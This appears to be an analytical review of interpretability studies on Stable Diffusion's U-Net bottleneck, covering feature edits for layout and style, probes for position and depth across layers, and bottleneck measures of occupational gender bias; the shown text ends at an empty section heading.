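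How good a score of 0.26 is depends on what a guess without the activations would score. Web pictures tend to have their subject near the centre and the sky at the top, so always predicting the usual place would score above zero. Tinaz and colleagues report no such baseline, but their results for the pass with the empty prompt provide an approximate one. Features from that pass also predicted the coarse layout at the first step, though less accurately. The only input to that pass at the first step is noise, which contains no information about the objects in the prompt, so its score must come from patterns in the noise and the way pictures are usually composed. The difference between the two passes' scores is therefore a better measure of what the prompt contributes than the 0.26 itself.

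The predictions became much more accurate by the middle step and improved little after that. Tinaz and colleagues conclude that the layout is mostly settled by the middle step. The later improvement looks small partly because the reference masks were sometimes less accurate than the late predictions. The bottleneck gave the least accurate predictions of the three blocks studied, which Tinaz and colleagues attribute to its coarser grid.

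The features also became more specific from the first step to the last. The average similarity between a feature's labels and their common centre rose from 0.588 to 0.664, while the average similarity between the centres of different features fell from 0.433 to 0.344. But the labels come from objects in the finished picture, so early features may get mixed labels partly because the objects are not yet in their final positions.

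### Putting an apple in the corner

Tinaz and colleagues also edited these features to find out whether the model uses them. One example is the prompt "An apple in a basket", which doesn't specify where in the picture the apple goes. The aim might be to put it in the bottom right quarter.

Let S be the 16 positions in the bottom right of the grid, and let C be the set of features with "apple" among their labels. The intended edit sets the coefficient of every feature in C to

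z_c = β at positions in S, and z_c = 0 at all other positions

where β is the strength of the edit. Decoding the altered coefficients would discard the roughly 40% of the variance that the SAE can't reproduce. Tinaz and colleagues therefore keep the original Δ and add the feature vectors to it directly:

Δ̃ = Δ + β·Σ f_c at positions in S

Δ̃ = Δ − Σ f_c at all other positions

Both sums run over the features in C. The same β did not suit every object, so β is also multiplied at each position by ‖z‖, the length of the coefficient vector there.

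The two versions of the edit differ slightly, although the paper presents them as equivalent. The first sets the coefficient to zero, which subtracts z_c·f_c, while the second subtracts f_c once regardless of z_c. If an apple feature has a coefficient of 3, the second version leaves it at 2, and if the coefficient is 0, it becomes −1. Inside S, β is so large that the difference hardly matters. Outside S, the second version may not remove the apple completely, so the vectors added inside S probably account for most of the edit's effect.

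An early edit made this change throughout the first 40% of the steps. At the first step, the altered Δ passes through the second residual block and the enlarging half of the U-Net, and changes the predicted noise in the bottom right. The next noisy latent can then contain a faint start of an apple in that corner, which later steps build on.

The experiment tested edits meant to place each of ten objects, including a bee, a book, a dog and an apple, in each quarter of the picture. A separate segmentation model scored how well each pixel matched the object's name. An edit succeeded if the centre of mass of these scores lay in the intended quarter. Edits succeeded 80% of the time when made early, 35% in the middle (the next 40% of the steps) and 23% at the end (the last 20%).

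The chance level of 25% is sound because an edit that does nothing leaves the object's centre in one of the four quarters, so it matches exactly one of the four targets. Tinaz and colleagues treat the 35% for middle edits as close to chance. If each of the 40 combinations of object and quarter supplied one picture, 35% would be 14 successes, and chance alone would produce at least that many about one time in ten. The 80% for early edits is far above chance, but the measure doesn't check whether the object is confined to its quarter or whether the picture still looks good. In the published examples, early edits left other things in place, such as the flower in the pictures of a bee.

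This is good evidence that the bottleneck can steer the layout of v1.4's pictures. It is less certain that it normally does so, because the early edits used a β of 4,000. Taken literally, the formula gives each apple feature a coefficient 4,000 times the length of the vector of original coefficients at that position. Coefficients this large don't occur in an ordinary run. The picture may remain intact because the residual blocks normalise their input, which would shrink very large values.

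Tinaz and colleagues suggest that such large edits are needed because the skip connections and the guidance pass with the empty prompt both carry unedited information around the bottleneck. The skip connections are a plausible cause, since Jeong and colleagues found in face models that the bottleneck has to match them. The guidance pass is a less plausible cause, because guidance amplifies an edit made only in the prompted pass. Another possible cause is that the early edits used features from the first step for 40% of the run, although the activations change during that time.

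The edits also differed in strength and duration, which complicates the comparison between stages. The middle edits used a β of 400 and the final ones 1,000. The early edits were ten times as strong as the middle ones and lasted twice as long as the final ones. Tinaz and colleagues say further tuning would probably improve their results. But the middle edits already distorted the pictures without moving the objects, so strength alone is unlikely to explain the difference between stages.

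The prompt had produced a large book and a teacup, and one edit, made in the middle of generation, was meant to restrict the book to the top left. Instead, the book stayed where it was and the teacup turned into a second book. At that stage, the bottleneck could evidently still influence what an object was, but it could no longer rearrange the scene.

The bottleneck features predict object positions best in the late steps, including the final one, but editing the features then doesn't move the objects. This is probably because the noisy latent already contains the layout by that point, and the skip connections carry it to the upsampling half regardless of what happens at the bottleneck.

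### Changing the style

For style, Tinaz and colleagues picked three features of the middle-step SAE by looking at their labels and at the pictures that activated them most. One goes with a cartoon look, one with beaches where both sea and sand are visible, and one with paintings. A style belongs to the whole picture, so they added the feature's vector at all 64 positions:

Δ̃ᵢⱼ = Δᵢⱼ + β·(‖zᵢⱼ‖ / Σ‖z‖)·f_c

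Here i and j are the row and column, and the sum runs over all positions. The fractions add up to 1, so β is a total divided among the positions. β was 8 for early edits and 10 for the others, so the average position received about 0.13 or 0.16 times the feature vector. The 4,000 in the apple experiment is a multiplier at each position, so it is not comparable with these values of β.

They applied the edits to 1,000 prompts, with these average results:

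| Stage of the edit | "Success" rate | Mean rise in CLIP similarity | LPIPS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 69% | 0.007 | 0.653 |
| Middle | 93% | 0.021 | 0.385 |
| Final | 78% | 0.006 | 0.114 |

The text of the paper swaps the early and final figures, but its detailed results for each feature give the order shown here.

Tinaz and colleagues counted an edit as a success if it made the picture even slightly more similar to the average of the CLIP vectors for the words in the feature's label list. This is a weak test. An edit that changed the picture at random might pass it about half the time, so the baseline success rate is closer to 50% than to zero.

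The final edits score 78% on this measure although they changed only minor details of texture, because a tiny but consistent shift towards the target is enough. The early edits score 69% for a different reason. Their LPIPS, which measures visual difference, is very high, and the examples show new compositions without the intended style. The middle edits are the most likely to have changed the style, because they have the highest success rate and raise similarity about three times as much as edits at the other stages. That rise is still only about a tenth of the original similarity of 0.199.

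The sea-and-sand feature had the highest success rate, 96% in the middle stage, but a beach is as much content as style. Adding sand to the picture raises its similarity to "sand" even if the style stays the same. The cartoon and painting features, at 94% and 88%, are better evidence about style.

The early edits may also not have used the right features. Tinaz and colleagues chose the three features at the middle step, then looked for the features with the most similar labels in the other SAEs. An early feature with labels similar to those of the cartoon feature may not represent a cartoon style. In the workshop version of their paper, they had picked early features directly, including ones that seemed to go with comic-book covers, computer screens and books. Adding these produced pictures with similar lines and edges but no consistent artistic style. They suggested that the early "books"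 feature might respond to anything shaped like a book. Both ways of choosing features led to the same result, which makes it more likely that early bottleneck features don't control style.

They also varied the strength of the cartoon edit, β, over a wide range. Early edits never reliably made the picture look like a cartoon, middle edits strengthened the cartoon look as β increased, and final edits changed little even at high β. For this feature at least, the difference between the stages doesn't depend on one choice of β.

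The experiments support a rough pattern in which bottleneck edits can change the layout early in denoising, the style in the middle, and only details of texture at the end.

### Following features from step to step

Tinaz and colleagues recorded activations at only three steps, so their results don't show when the model passes from one stage to the next. Yeung, Poduval and colleagues (2026), in *Residualized Temporal Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Diffusion Models*, compared the same update Δ in v1.5 at all 50 steps and found two long stretches within which the activations resemble each other. The first lasts roughly 10 to 15 steps. The second covers the rest, and its activations differ mainly in overall size.

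This suggests that the main change comes before the middle of the run. If v1.4 behaves like v1.5, the early edits, which ran for 20 steps, covered all of the first stretch and part of the second. The middle and last steps that Tinaz and colleagues recorded both fall in the second stretch, which fits their finding that the layout predictions improved little between those two steps. But similar activations don't prove that the layout is fixed. An edit that began at step 15 would test that more directly.

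Yeung and colleagues also trained an SAE whose features extend over time. They took the activations at one position at six steps, about ten steps apart, and fitted a linear prediction of each from the one before. These predictions explained about 67% of the variance, so the bottleneck at one step largely continues what was there ten steps earlier. To concentrate on what was new, they trained the SAE on the first activation and on the remainders

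rᵢ = aᵢ − (Wᵢ·aᵢ₋₁ + bᵢ)

where aᵢ is the activation at the i-th of the six steps, after scaling, and Wᵢ and bᵢ define the prediction. A single feature can then describe something that appears at one moment and persists afterwards. For 64% of the features, at least three fifths of the effect fell on one of the five intervals between the recorded steps. When they trained an SAE on the unprocessed activations instead, the figure was 4%.

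One test of whether these features record real timing changed the prompt partway through generation, for example from a cat to a tiger, using 290 pairs of prompts and four different switch times. The five features that changed most gave the right time in 60% of cases, compared with 25% by chance. For the SAE trained on unprocessed activations, the same calculation did no better than chance, because nearly all of its features had their main effect at the start.

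About a fifth of the new SAE's features had their main effect in the last two intervals. One of them was associated with necklaces on display busts and was most active on the necklace and bust at the very end. New content therefore still appears at the bottleneck late in the run, when edits on v1.4 hardly change the image. Yeung and colleagues leave open what their features mean and whether they cause anything.

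An edit may not need to last for many steps. Ijishakin, Ang and colleagues (2024) report in *H-Space Sparse Autoencoders* that changing one SAE feature at one step was enough to change the picture meaningfully, a much smaller intervention than adding every "apple" feature for 20 steps. Their abstract doesn't name the diffusion model, so the result can't count as evidence about v1.4. Repeating the apple edit in v1.4 with one feature at a single step, and varying that step, would show whether such a small change can move an object there and how late it still works.

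## How does the bottleneck differ from the model's other layers?

Tinaz and colleagues predicted object positions less accurately from the bottleneck than from the other two blocks they studied. A property that researchers can read from the bottleneck may therefore be as easy or easier to read from other layers. Other studies have compared the layers more widely, and which layer is easiest to read from depends on the property.

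### Shape

Normally, all sixteen cross-attention layers of v1.4 receive the same prompt vectors. In their simplest test, Voynov and colleagues instead gave "green lizard" to the 8×8 layer and the nearest 16×16 layer on either side, and "red cube" to the other thirteen. The picture showed a red lizard. When they swapped the prompts, it showed a green cube.

Three of the sixteen layers were thus enough to determine the object. The picture contained a lizard even though "cube" had already influenced the activations reaching the middle through five earlier layers, and eight later layers supplied the word again.

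This is causal evidence about where the prompt sets the shape, but it doesn't show where the network keeps that information afterwards. Two of the three layers also lie outside the bottleneck. In a related test, Voynov and colleagues replaced the words with vectors fitted to a few photographs of particular objects. They gave the first object's vectors to only two layers, the 8×8 layer and the first 16×16 layer on the way up, and the second object's vectors to the rest. The picture still had the first object's shape, but the second object's appearance was more dominant than when three layers received the first object's vectors. The 8×8 layer probably shares control of shape with its neighbours.

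In *Revelio*, Kim, Thomas and Ghadiyaram (2024) compared the layers of v1.5 using real photographs. They added noise to each photograph's latent, ran the U-Net with an empty prompt, and recorded activations from its middle block and several of its decoder blocks. Because the prompt was empty, differences between activations came from the photographs and the noise. They then trained a separate SAE on each block and looked at the ten photographs that activated each feature most.

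To measure whether those ten photographs belonged to the same category, they took the standard deviation of their category numbers and averaged it over 1,000 features. A lower value means purer features:

| Block | Grid | Pet breeds | Caltech-101 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Middle | 8×8 | 9.48 | 9.35 | 25.35 |
| First on the way up | 8×8 | 9.90 | 15.65 | 29.10 |
| Second on the way up | 16×16 | 8.59 | 21.33 | 34.3 |
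| Third on the way up | 32×32 | 9.67 | 25.61 | 36.38 |

Caltech-101 contains very different kinds of objects, such as sailing ships and elephants, and the bottleneck features separate them best. Kim and colleagues suggest that coarse shape is enough for this task. The bottleneck also scores best on the larger ImageNet dataset.

The 16×16 block has the purest features for pet breeds, but the standard deviation of category numbers is a poor measure of purity here. The numbers are arbitrary, yet breeds 3 and 4 count as more alike than breeds 3 and 30. Ten photographs drawn at random from 37 equally common breeds would give a standard deviation of about 10, so none of the blocks does much better than chance. With 101 equally common categories, random photographs would give about 28, which makes the bottleneck's 9.35 on Caltech-101 much more convincing.

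The small classifiers that Kim and colleagues trained on the same blocks give better evidence about breeds. A classifier on the middle block identified the breed correctly in 69.97% of the test photographs at noise level 25 out of 1,000, where the picture is almost clean, and in 68.03% at level 200. For the 16×16 block on the way up, the figures were 88.61% and 86.89%. Accuracy therefore differed by about 19 percentage points between the blocks but only about two between the noise levels. Both levels fall in the last fifth of a normal run, so the comparison is weak evidence about the early steps.

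Guessing would be right less than 3% of the time, so the bottleneck contains a good deal of information about breed. The classifiers have several convolutional layers, so this information need not be encoded linearly. Accuracy dips at the first block on the way up and rises only at the 16×16 block, possibly because that block receives skip connections from the 16×16 stage on the way down, which carry details the bottleneck lacks.

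### Position

In the pet photographs, the bottleneck features that Kim and colleagues examined tended to group animals by their position in the frame, regardless of breed. But the researchers had averaged the activations over the whole grid before training the SAEs, so the channels themselves must contain some information about position.

In *Latent Diffusion U-Net Representations Contain Positional Embeddings and Anomalies*, Loos and Linhardt (2025) tested whether U-Net activations encode position in v1.5 and two later Stable Diffusion models. They took 500 photographs from five ImageNet categories, including tiger cats and volcanoes, and added a little noise. They then trained a linear probe to predict an activation's row and column from the activation alone.

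In v1.5, the probe was more than 90% accurate on new photographs from the third down block to the second up block. These blocks, which include the middle block, work at 16×16 or 8×8. On an 8×8 grid, guessing would give the right row one time in eight. The probe did worse on the outer blocks, even when it had to predict only a rough position. These results agree with the finding that some bottleneck SAE features in v1.4 fire only in one corner or along one edge.

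Information about position can make two unrelated patches look alike. As a simplified model, suppose the activations at the same position in two pictures are

h₁ = c₁ + p and h₂ = c₂ + p

where c₁ and c₂ represent what each patch shows and p represents where it is. If the three vectors are at right angles to one another, and c₁ and c₂ have the same length ‖c‖, the cosine similarity of the activations is

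‖p‖² / (‖c‖² + ‖p‖²)

If p is half as long as c₁ and c₂, the similarity is 0.2 even though the patches have nothing in common. The top of a doctor's head and the top of a volcano could get this score just because both are near the top of the frame. Subtracting the average activation at each position before comparing pictures would remove p in this model.

Loos and Linhardt found a further problem at the corners, where activations are often unusually similar to one another, even between different pictures. To rule out the content as the cause, they compared the same regions of each picture in two ways. They either cropped the picture before running the U-Net, so that these regions lay at its edge, or ran the U-Net on the whole picture and discarded the outermost positions afterwards. In several layers, the corners were more similar when the picture was cropped first. The results for the rest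 of the border were inconclusive.

They also found small patches, mostly of 2×2 positions, with abnormally large activations that resemble each other. About a quarter of the pictures in v1.5 had at least one. These patches can dominate an average over the grid and distort SAE training. If an activation is five times as long as usual, the same relative error adds 25 times as much to the squared loss.

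The large activations affect the 16×16 and 32×32 up-sampling blocks. Loos and Linhardt don't report them in the bottleneck, but they located the patches by inspecting the 16×16 block, so they could have missed any that occur only in the bottleneck. On present evidence, position is the main concern for studies of the bottleneck, while large activations are more of a concern for the 16×16 block that gave Kim and colleagues their best classifications.

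A linear probe can also predict the foreground or the depth with fair accuracy from position alone, because the subject of a picture is usually near the centre and the nearest ground is usually at the bottom.

### Depth and foreground

Chen, Viégas and Wattenberg (2023), in *Beyond Surface Statistics*, trained linear probes to predict depth and foreground from the activations of v1.4. They generated 1,000 pictures in 15 steps each and kept 617 after removing unsuitable ones, such as distorted pictures and flat comic art. They used two existing image-recognition models to produce the labels. TRACER marked the most prominent objects, and MiDaS estimated how near each pixel was.

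The probes used the output of self-attention, the part of each attention layer in which positions in the picture exchange information with one another. At the bottleneck, this output contributes to Δ, the update that Tinaz and colleagues studied. The depth probe computes

d̂ = Interp(W·h)

where W has one weight per channel and applies to every position, and Interp enlarges the result to 512×512 pixels. Chen and colleagues trained separate probes for each of the 16 layers and 15 steps, using 246 pictures for training and 371 for testing.

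They scored the foreground with the Dice coefficient, which for a predicted area A and a reference area B is

2·|A ∩ B| / (|A| + |B|)

A perfect match gives 1. For depth they used the root mean squared error, where lower is better. The self-attention layers on the way up gave these averages:

| | Foreground (Dice) | Depth error |
|---|---|---|
| Step 5 of 15 | 0.84 | 0.53 |
| Step 15 of 15 | 0.85 | 0.47 |
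| Best result from a U-Net with random weights, step 15 | 0.30 | 0.95 |

Almost all the improvement came in the first five steps, when the decoded picture still looked like noise. In one example, a probe outlined the main object at the second step, while TRACER could not find it in the decoded picture.

The bottleneck's depth error at the last step was 0.594, far lower than that of the network with random weights but higher than those of all five 16×16 layers, which ranged from 0.559 to 0.474. Part of the difference from the 16×16 layers must come from the bottleneck's grid, which is too coarse to capture the outline of an arm or a chair leg. Scoring every layer on an 8×8 grid would show whether the bottleneck also contains less information about depth.

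Comparison with a network with random weights is not enough to rule out that the probes use position, because that network may lack positional information that v1.4 learned in training. A probe given only the coordinates would be a better control. Chen and colleagues think it unlikely that their probes memorised where objects usually appear, since the pictures vary widely and the predicted masks follow details such as limbs. Position may still account for part of the scores.

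Their interventions are stronger evidence. To move the foreground, they shifted its mask by 90 to 120 pixels in each direction. They then adjusted the activations until the probe's output matched the shifted mask. In its simplest form, each adjustment is

h ← h − η·∂L/∂h

where L measures the mismatch between the probe's output and the new mask, and η is the size of the adjustment. They made these edits in the self-attention layers on the way up during the first five steps. Five shifts for each of the 371 test pictures gave 1,855 edits. The median Dice coefficient between the target mask and the foreground of the new picture was 0.69, compared with 0.46 for the original picture.

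These edits changed the noisy latent directly and affected the bottleneck activations only through it, at the next step. Together with the apple experiment, this suggests that several parts of the U-Net, including the bottleneck, can steer the layout early in generation.

For depth, Chen and colleagues edited all 16 self-attention layers during the first three steps, which worked better than editing fewer layers. The median error relative to the shifted depth map fell from 1.02 to 0.63. The bottleneck was one of the edited layers, but the experiment doesn't isolate its contribution.

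The researchers also inserted a second object at increasing depths. It became blurred in some pictures and smaller in one. The change in size is weak evidence that the model represents perspective, because they had made the object smaller in the target depth map.

The 16×16 block on the way up also did best in tests on real photographs. Zhan, Zheng and colleagues, in *A General Protocol to Probe Large Vision Models for 3D Physical Understanding*, trained linear classifiers on Stable Diffusion activations to predict properties of pairs of regions, such as which is farther away or whether one is the other's shadow. They tried four stages on the way down, four on the way up, and many noise levels. The second stage on the way up was best for all seven properties they tested.

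For depth, it scored 99.2 on a scale where guessing gives 50 and a perfect ranking gives 100. But the question is fairly easy, and a version of CLIP got the same score. Zhan and colleagues did not test the middle block separately, so their search doesn't establish how the bottleneck compares with other layers.

### Colour and texture

Colour depends much more on the outer layers. Voynov and colleagues generated pictures from 64 pairs of prompts. Each prompt named an object, a colour and a style, such as "Blue car, impressionism" or "Red house, graffiti". They first gave every cross-attention layer the first prompt, then switched more and more layers to the second, from the 8×8 layer outwards. They used CLIP to measure whether each picture's object, colour and style better matched the first prompt or the second.

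The object changed once the coarse layers had the second prompt, but the colour changed fully only when all the layers had it. Style was somewhere in between. In the last stage of the experiment, Voynov and colleagues switched all ten layers at 32×32 and 64×64 to the second prompt at once. The result places most of the control over colour in those ten layers, but it doesn't show which grid size matters more.

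The attention weights follow the same pattern. Voynov and colleagues used 2,000 prompts that combined an object with a word for its appearance, such as "fluffy" or "rustic". The layers at 8×8 and 16×16 gave relatively more weight to the object, while the layers at 32×32 and 64×64 gave relatively more to its appearance. These weights are only correlational evidence, but they support the prompt-swapping results.

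Texture is less clearly confined to the outer layers. Kim and colleagues found features for textures such as grass in the 32×32 block on the way up, where accuracy on pet breeds had already dropped sharply. But Zhan and colleagues found that features from the 16×16 stage were best for telling whether two regions were made of the same material. Their score for material was only 81.5, the lowest of the seven properties. It came from almost clean pictures, possibly because the relevant surface detail is hard to recover from noisy ones.

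In *Deep Dreams Are Made of This* (May 2026), Szokalski and Modrzejewski found varied features within a single layer. They studied an attention layer in the 16×16 upsampling block of a version of v1.5 fine-tuned on pictures in many artistic styles, and searched for latents that activated individual SAE features as strongly as possible.

The search started from a picture made by strengthening the feature during generation. It then changed the latent in small steps to increase the feature's activation, with penalties to keep the latent within the range the decoder can handle. For some features, it also added the amount of noise the U-Net would expect at the chosen step.

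One feature produced strokes running from the top left to the bottom right. The pictures that activated it most shared a diagonal composition but no object or texture. Other features produced human figures, roses, cables and the foam of a waterfall. This layer therefore contains features for composition as well as objects and texture, so the bottleneck is not the only layer that encodes composition. When Szokalski and Modrzejewski visualised single channels instead of SAE features, the results were much less clear. One channel produced a mixture of eyes, noses, paws and feathers.

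The study has no numerical measure of how well people can interpret the images. The search also depends heavily on its starting picture, and without one it produced only noise. The diagonal feature's activation reached 10.6, compared with a peak of about 3 to 4 in ordinary use, so the images may exaggerate what the feature normally responds to. In a simpler test on early convolutional layers of v1.5, the visualisations showed geometric and colour patterns, which is consistent with the outer layers contributing more to surface appearance.

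The table lists the layers with the best evidence for each property:

| Property | Layers | Model | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Object shape | Cross-attention at 8×8 and neighbouring 16×16 layers | v1.4 | Intervention with two prompts |
| Broad object category | Middle block | v1.5 | SAE features, correlational |
| Pet breed | 16×16 block on the way up | v1.5 | Classifier, correlational |
| Position in the frame | 8×8 and 16×16 blocks, including the middle | v1.5 | Linear probe, correlational |
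| Foreground | Self-attention on the way up | v1.4 | Linear probe and intervention |
| Depth | 16×16 self-attention on the way up | v1.4 | Linear probe; intervention on all 16 layers together |
| Colour | Cross-attention at 32×32 and 64×64 | v1.4 | Intervention with two prompts |
| Texture | 32×32 block on the way up | v1.5 | SAE features judged by eye |

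## How does the bottleneck represent a person's occupation and appearance?

The comparisons between layers covered objects, positions and surfaces, but not people. Research on people has mostly started from the finished pictures, because v1.4 draws some occupations almost entirely as men and others almost entirely as women. If the bottleneck helps determine who appears in a picture, its activations should show some trace of this gender imbalance.

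### What v1.4 draws when given only an occupation

In *Stable Bias* (2023), an early audit of v1.4, Luccioni, Akiki and colleagues generated 210 pictures for each of 146 occupations, using prompts of the form "Photo portrait of a doctor". They had a captioning model describe every picture and counted the gendered words, rather than assigning a gender to each figure. Of the v1.4 captions that mentioned a gender, 38% referred to a woman and 62% to a man, whereas women hold about 47% of these jobs in the United States.

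The averages combine occupations with very different results. The captions mentioned a woman for 99.5% of nurses, 66% of teachers, 36% of scientists, 13% of doctors and 2% of engineers.

The same researchers also compared the pictures directly. They generated 2,040 pictures from prompts that did name a gender and an ethnicity, and sorted them into 24 clusters of similar pictures. They then checked which clusters the occupation pictures fell into. The table gives the share that fell into clusters where "woman" was one of the two most common gender words. Each row covers a fifth of the occupations:

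| Women among US workers | Share for v1.4 | Share for v1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 7.5% | 8.5% | 6.2% |
| 26.5% | 15.2% | 9.5% |
| 47.1% | 32.2% | 25.8% |
| 68.4% | 54.3% | 53.7% |
| 86.8% | 83.0% | 86.1% |

V1.4 comes close to the US figures at both ends but draws too few women in between. V1.5 draws even fewer in the second and third rows. The bottleneck measurements below come from v1.5, so they may overstate the imbalance in v1.4.

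Ethnicity followed a similar pattern. Black workers make up 22.1% of the US workforce in the fifth of occupations where they are most common. For those occupations, 16.8% of v1.4's pictures fell into clusters that prominently featured "Black".

Age varies with occupation too. *Social Biases through the Text-to-Image Generation Lens* (2023) reports that Stable Diffusion drew people aged 18 to 40 in at least 98% of its pictures of bartenders, computer programmers, telemarketers and electricians. People aged 40 to 60 made up at least 60% of its CEOs, custodians and clergy. When prompted only for a person, the model drew women in 66% of its pictures, so the shortage of women in many occupations probably doesn't come from a general tendency to draw men.

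Gupta and Brown (2026) reported quite different numbers in *Newer Is Not Fairer*, which tested v1.5 and three newer models on 20 occupations, with 100 pictures per occupation and model. DeepFace, a face-analysis program, labelled 77.0% of the v1.5 figures as men. In the ten occupations that the researchers chose as historically female, women fell 41 percentage points short of their share of the US workforce. Luccioni and colleagues' clusters show almost no shortfall for v1.5 in the occupations with the highest share of women.

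The model version can't explain this gap, because both audits tested v1.5. The wording of the prompts probably explains only a little of it. Gupta and Brown used five wordings, and the share of men varied between them with an average standard deviation of 9.6 points. With only 20 pictures per wording, chance alone would produce much of that variation. The labels are a likelier cause. DeepFace was trained mainly on real photographs, and the researchers' setting lets it return a label even if it detects no face. One researcher checked 50 pictures by eye and agreed with 48 of the labels, but that sample is too small to rule out errors in particular occupations.

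The exact share of women in pictures of an occupation is uncertain. Teachers are mostly women in the v1.4 audit but at least 76% men in Gupta and Brown's pictures from v1.5. In both audits, almost all engineers and construction workers are men.

### Comparing "a doctor" with "a female doctor"

Zeng, Chen and Wong, at the University of Waterloo, looked for this pattern at the bottleneck of v1.5, first in *Decoding Diffusion* and then in *SCALEX*. They recorded m, the output of the middle block, and treated its 1,280×8×8 numbers as one long vector. For a doctor, the measurement goes as follows:

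1. The software runs the model on a neutral prompt, such as "A doctor examining an X-ray in a radiology room", and saves the bottleneck vector h₀.
2. It starts again from the same noise with "female" added before "doctor", which gives h_f, and then with "male", which gives h_m.
3. It computes how far each of these vectors is from h₀.
4. It repeats this for other scenes and other starting noise, and averages the results.

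The measure of distance is cosine distance, which depends on the angle between two vectors and ignores their lengths:

d(a, b) = 1 − (a·b) / (‖a‖·‖b‖)

The result for an occupation is the difference between the two distances:

Δ = d(h_f, h₀) − d(h_m, h₀)

Suppose the female version is 0.120 from the neutral vector and the male version is 0.103 from it. Then Δ is 0.017, so the neutral prompt is closer to the male version. A negative Δ would mean it is closer to the female version.

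The noise must be the same each time because it also affects the bottleneck, so vectors from different noise would differ even for identical prompts. Even with the same noise, the composition can change. The calculation compares each of the 64 positions with the same position in the other vector, so Δ also increases if "female" moves the doctor, or changes the room behind her, more than "male" does. The researchers count such changes as part of the association if they occur consistently. That is reasonable for finding stereotypes, but it means Δ doesn't measure gender alone.

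### The consistency adapter

The researchers added an adapter called LCM-LoRA to v1.5 because bottleneck vectors vary from step to step. LCM-LoRA is a small, removable set of changes to the model's weights. It turns Stable Diffusion into a latent consistency model, which is designed to produce the finished picture in a single step.

When a sampler adds no noise of its own, the starting noise determines the whole path to the finished latent. A consistency model learns a function

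f(xₜ, c, t) ≈ x₀

that jumps from any point xₜ on that path to its end. In normal use, the sampler adds some noise back and repeats the jump, for two to six passes in all. For these measurements, the researchers keep only the bottleneck vector from the first pass. Each prompt then gives one vector per starting noise, with no need to choose a step, in about 1.1 seconds.

The adapter changes the network, however, so the vectors don't come from plain v1.5. *SCALEX* argues that the two versions should have similar bottlenecks because training pushes the adapted model towards the original's finished pictures. But that training constrains only the output, which the adapted network could compute in a different way. The adapted model also has to produce a definite face for the doctor in its first pass, while plain v1.5 produces only a vague estimate at that point. The adapted model's bottleneck may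 therefore contain more information about appearance in the first pass than the original's.

In one check, the researchers took a direction from "male" to "female" out of the adapted model and added it to the bottleneck of plain v1.5. The example pictures changed accordingly, which suggests that the direction has a similar effect in both models. This doesn't show that plain v1.5 would put the occupations in the same order. Computing Δ at several of its ordinary steps would test that.

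### Ten occupations

The researchers measured Δ for ten occupations in v1.5 and SDXL. They also generated pictures from the neutral prompts and had CLIP choose between "a photo of a man" and "a photo of a woman" for each one:

| Occupation | Δ, v1.5 | Women, v1.5 | Δ, SDXL | Women, SDXL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher | −0.0003 | 58.33% | 0.0107 | 60.00% |
| Scientist | 0.0088 | 41.67% | 0.0172 | 33.33% |
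| Chef | 0.0138 | 11.67% | 0.0185 | 3.33% |
| Lawyer | 0.0145 | 25.00% | 0.0398 | 10.00% |
| Farmer | 0.0153 | 23.33% | 0.0472 | 10.00% |
| Doctor | 0.0170 | 45.00% | 0.0371 | 23.33% |
| Police officer | 0.0295 | 10.00% | 0.0616 | 6.67% |
| Engineer | 0.0394 | 1.67% | 0.0428 | 6.67% |
| Construction worker | 0.0428 | 1.67% | 0.0736 | 0.00% |
| Pilot | 0.0470 | 1.67% | 0.0917 | 0.00% |

In v1.5, occupations with a higher Δ generally have fewer women in their pictures. The rank correlation, which compares only the order of the occupations, is about −0.83. Doctor is the clearest exception, with the second-highest share of women but only the sixth-lowest Δ. Without doctor, the correlation is about −0.93. In SDXL the correlation is about −0.78, and the main exception is chef.

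The v1.5 figures are the same in both papers, so the later paper isn't an independent replication of the earlier result. The figures are also less precise than they look, because every percentage is a multiple of one sixtieth. This suggests 60 pictures per occupation, so 1.67% would be a single picture.

The order of the occupations is more informative than the sign of Δ. An occupation with a Δ of zero may still favour one gender, since in SDXL a Δ of 0.0107 goes with 60% women. If "female" generally changes a picture more than "male" does, every Δ will be too high by a similar amount, which would make an evenly balanced occupation look male but leave the order intact.

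Comparing the size of Δ between models is also risky. SDXL's bottleneck has a 32×32 grid, with sixteen times as many numbers as v1.5's, so its distances may not be on the same scale. The pictures are better evidence that SDXL has the stronger imbalance. On average, 15% of its figures are women, compared with 22% for v1.5. Gupta and Brown also found a larger imbalance in SDXL, with 81.0% men compared with 77.0% in v1.5.

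### What the average leaves open

A high average Δ might mean that the word "pilot" moves every bottleneck vector towards the male version, but it can also mostly reflect how many of the pictures show men. If a starting noise already produces a male pilot, adding "male" changes little and adding "female" changes a lot, so Δ is positive. If the noise produces a woman, Δ is negative.

In the simplest version, each male picture contributes +a and each female picture −a. If p is the share of women, the average is

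Δ = a·(1 − 2p)

The figures for pilots give *a* as about 0.049. The formula then predicts 0.008 for scientists, close to the measured 0.0088. But it predicts 0.005 for doctors and 0.037 for chefs, where the measured values are 0.0170 and 0.0138. The numbers of men and women therefore don't fully explain the results, though they could account for much of the overall trend.

Results for each starting noise would help separate the two explanations. If the bottleneck mainly reflects whether each picture shows a man or a woman, the values for doctors should form two groups, one positive and one negative. If "doctor" itself leans male, most values should be positive even when the figure is a woman.

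### Why doctors don't fit

The prompts may explain the result for doctors. They describe whole scenes, and several include other people, such as a nurse, a child being examined, patients or a team of colleagues. CLIP labels the whole picture, so it could label a picture of a male doctor "woman" because of a female nurse or patient. In the v1.4 audit, which used single portraits, only 13% of the captions for doctors mentioned a woman. That share would be much more consistent with the doctors' Δ than 45% is.

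The figure for pilots may have the opposite problem. Their prompts include landing an airliner at a busy airport and flying a small plane over a landscape, which could produce pictures of an aircraft with nobody visible. CLIP had no "neither" option, so it would have labeled any such picture a man or a woman. The v1.4 captions mentioned a woman for 20% of pilots, far more than the 1.67% here.

A few of the supposedly neutral prompts also contain gendered words. One mentions a teacher with "her students", another a lawyer at "his desk", and the scientist prompts include one "his" and one "her". *Decoding Diffusion* describes writing gendered descriptions first and then removing the gendered words, so these may be leftovers. They affect at most two of the ten scenes for any occupation, which is too few to produce the overall trend, but they could noticeably shift the result for teachers.

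Nine of the ten occupations also appear in the v1.4 audit. For these, the rank correlation between Δ and the share of v1.4 captions that mention a woman is only about −0.54. The two sets of pictures also agree only moderately with each other, at about 0.63, so the weaker result may come more from the different prompts, labels and model versions than from the bottleneck vectors.

### CLIP as both part of the model and judge

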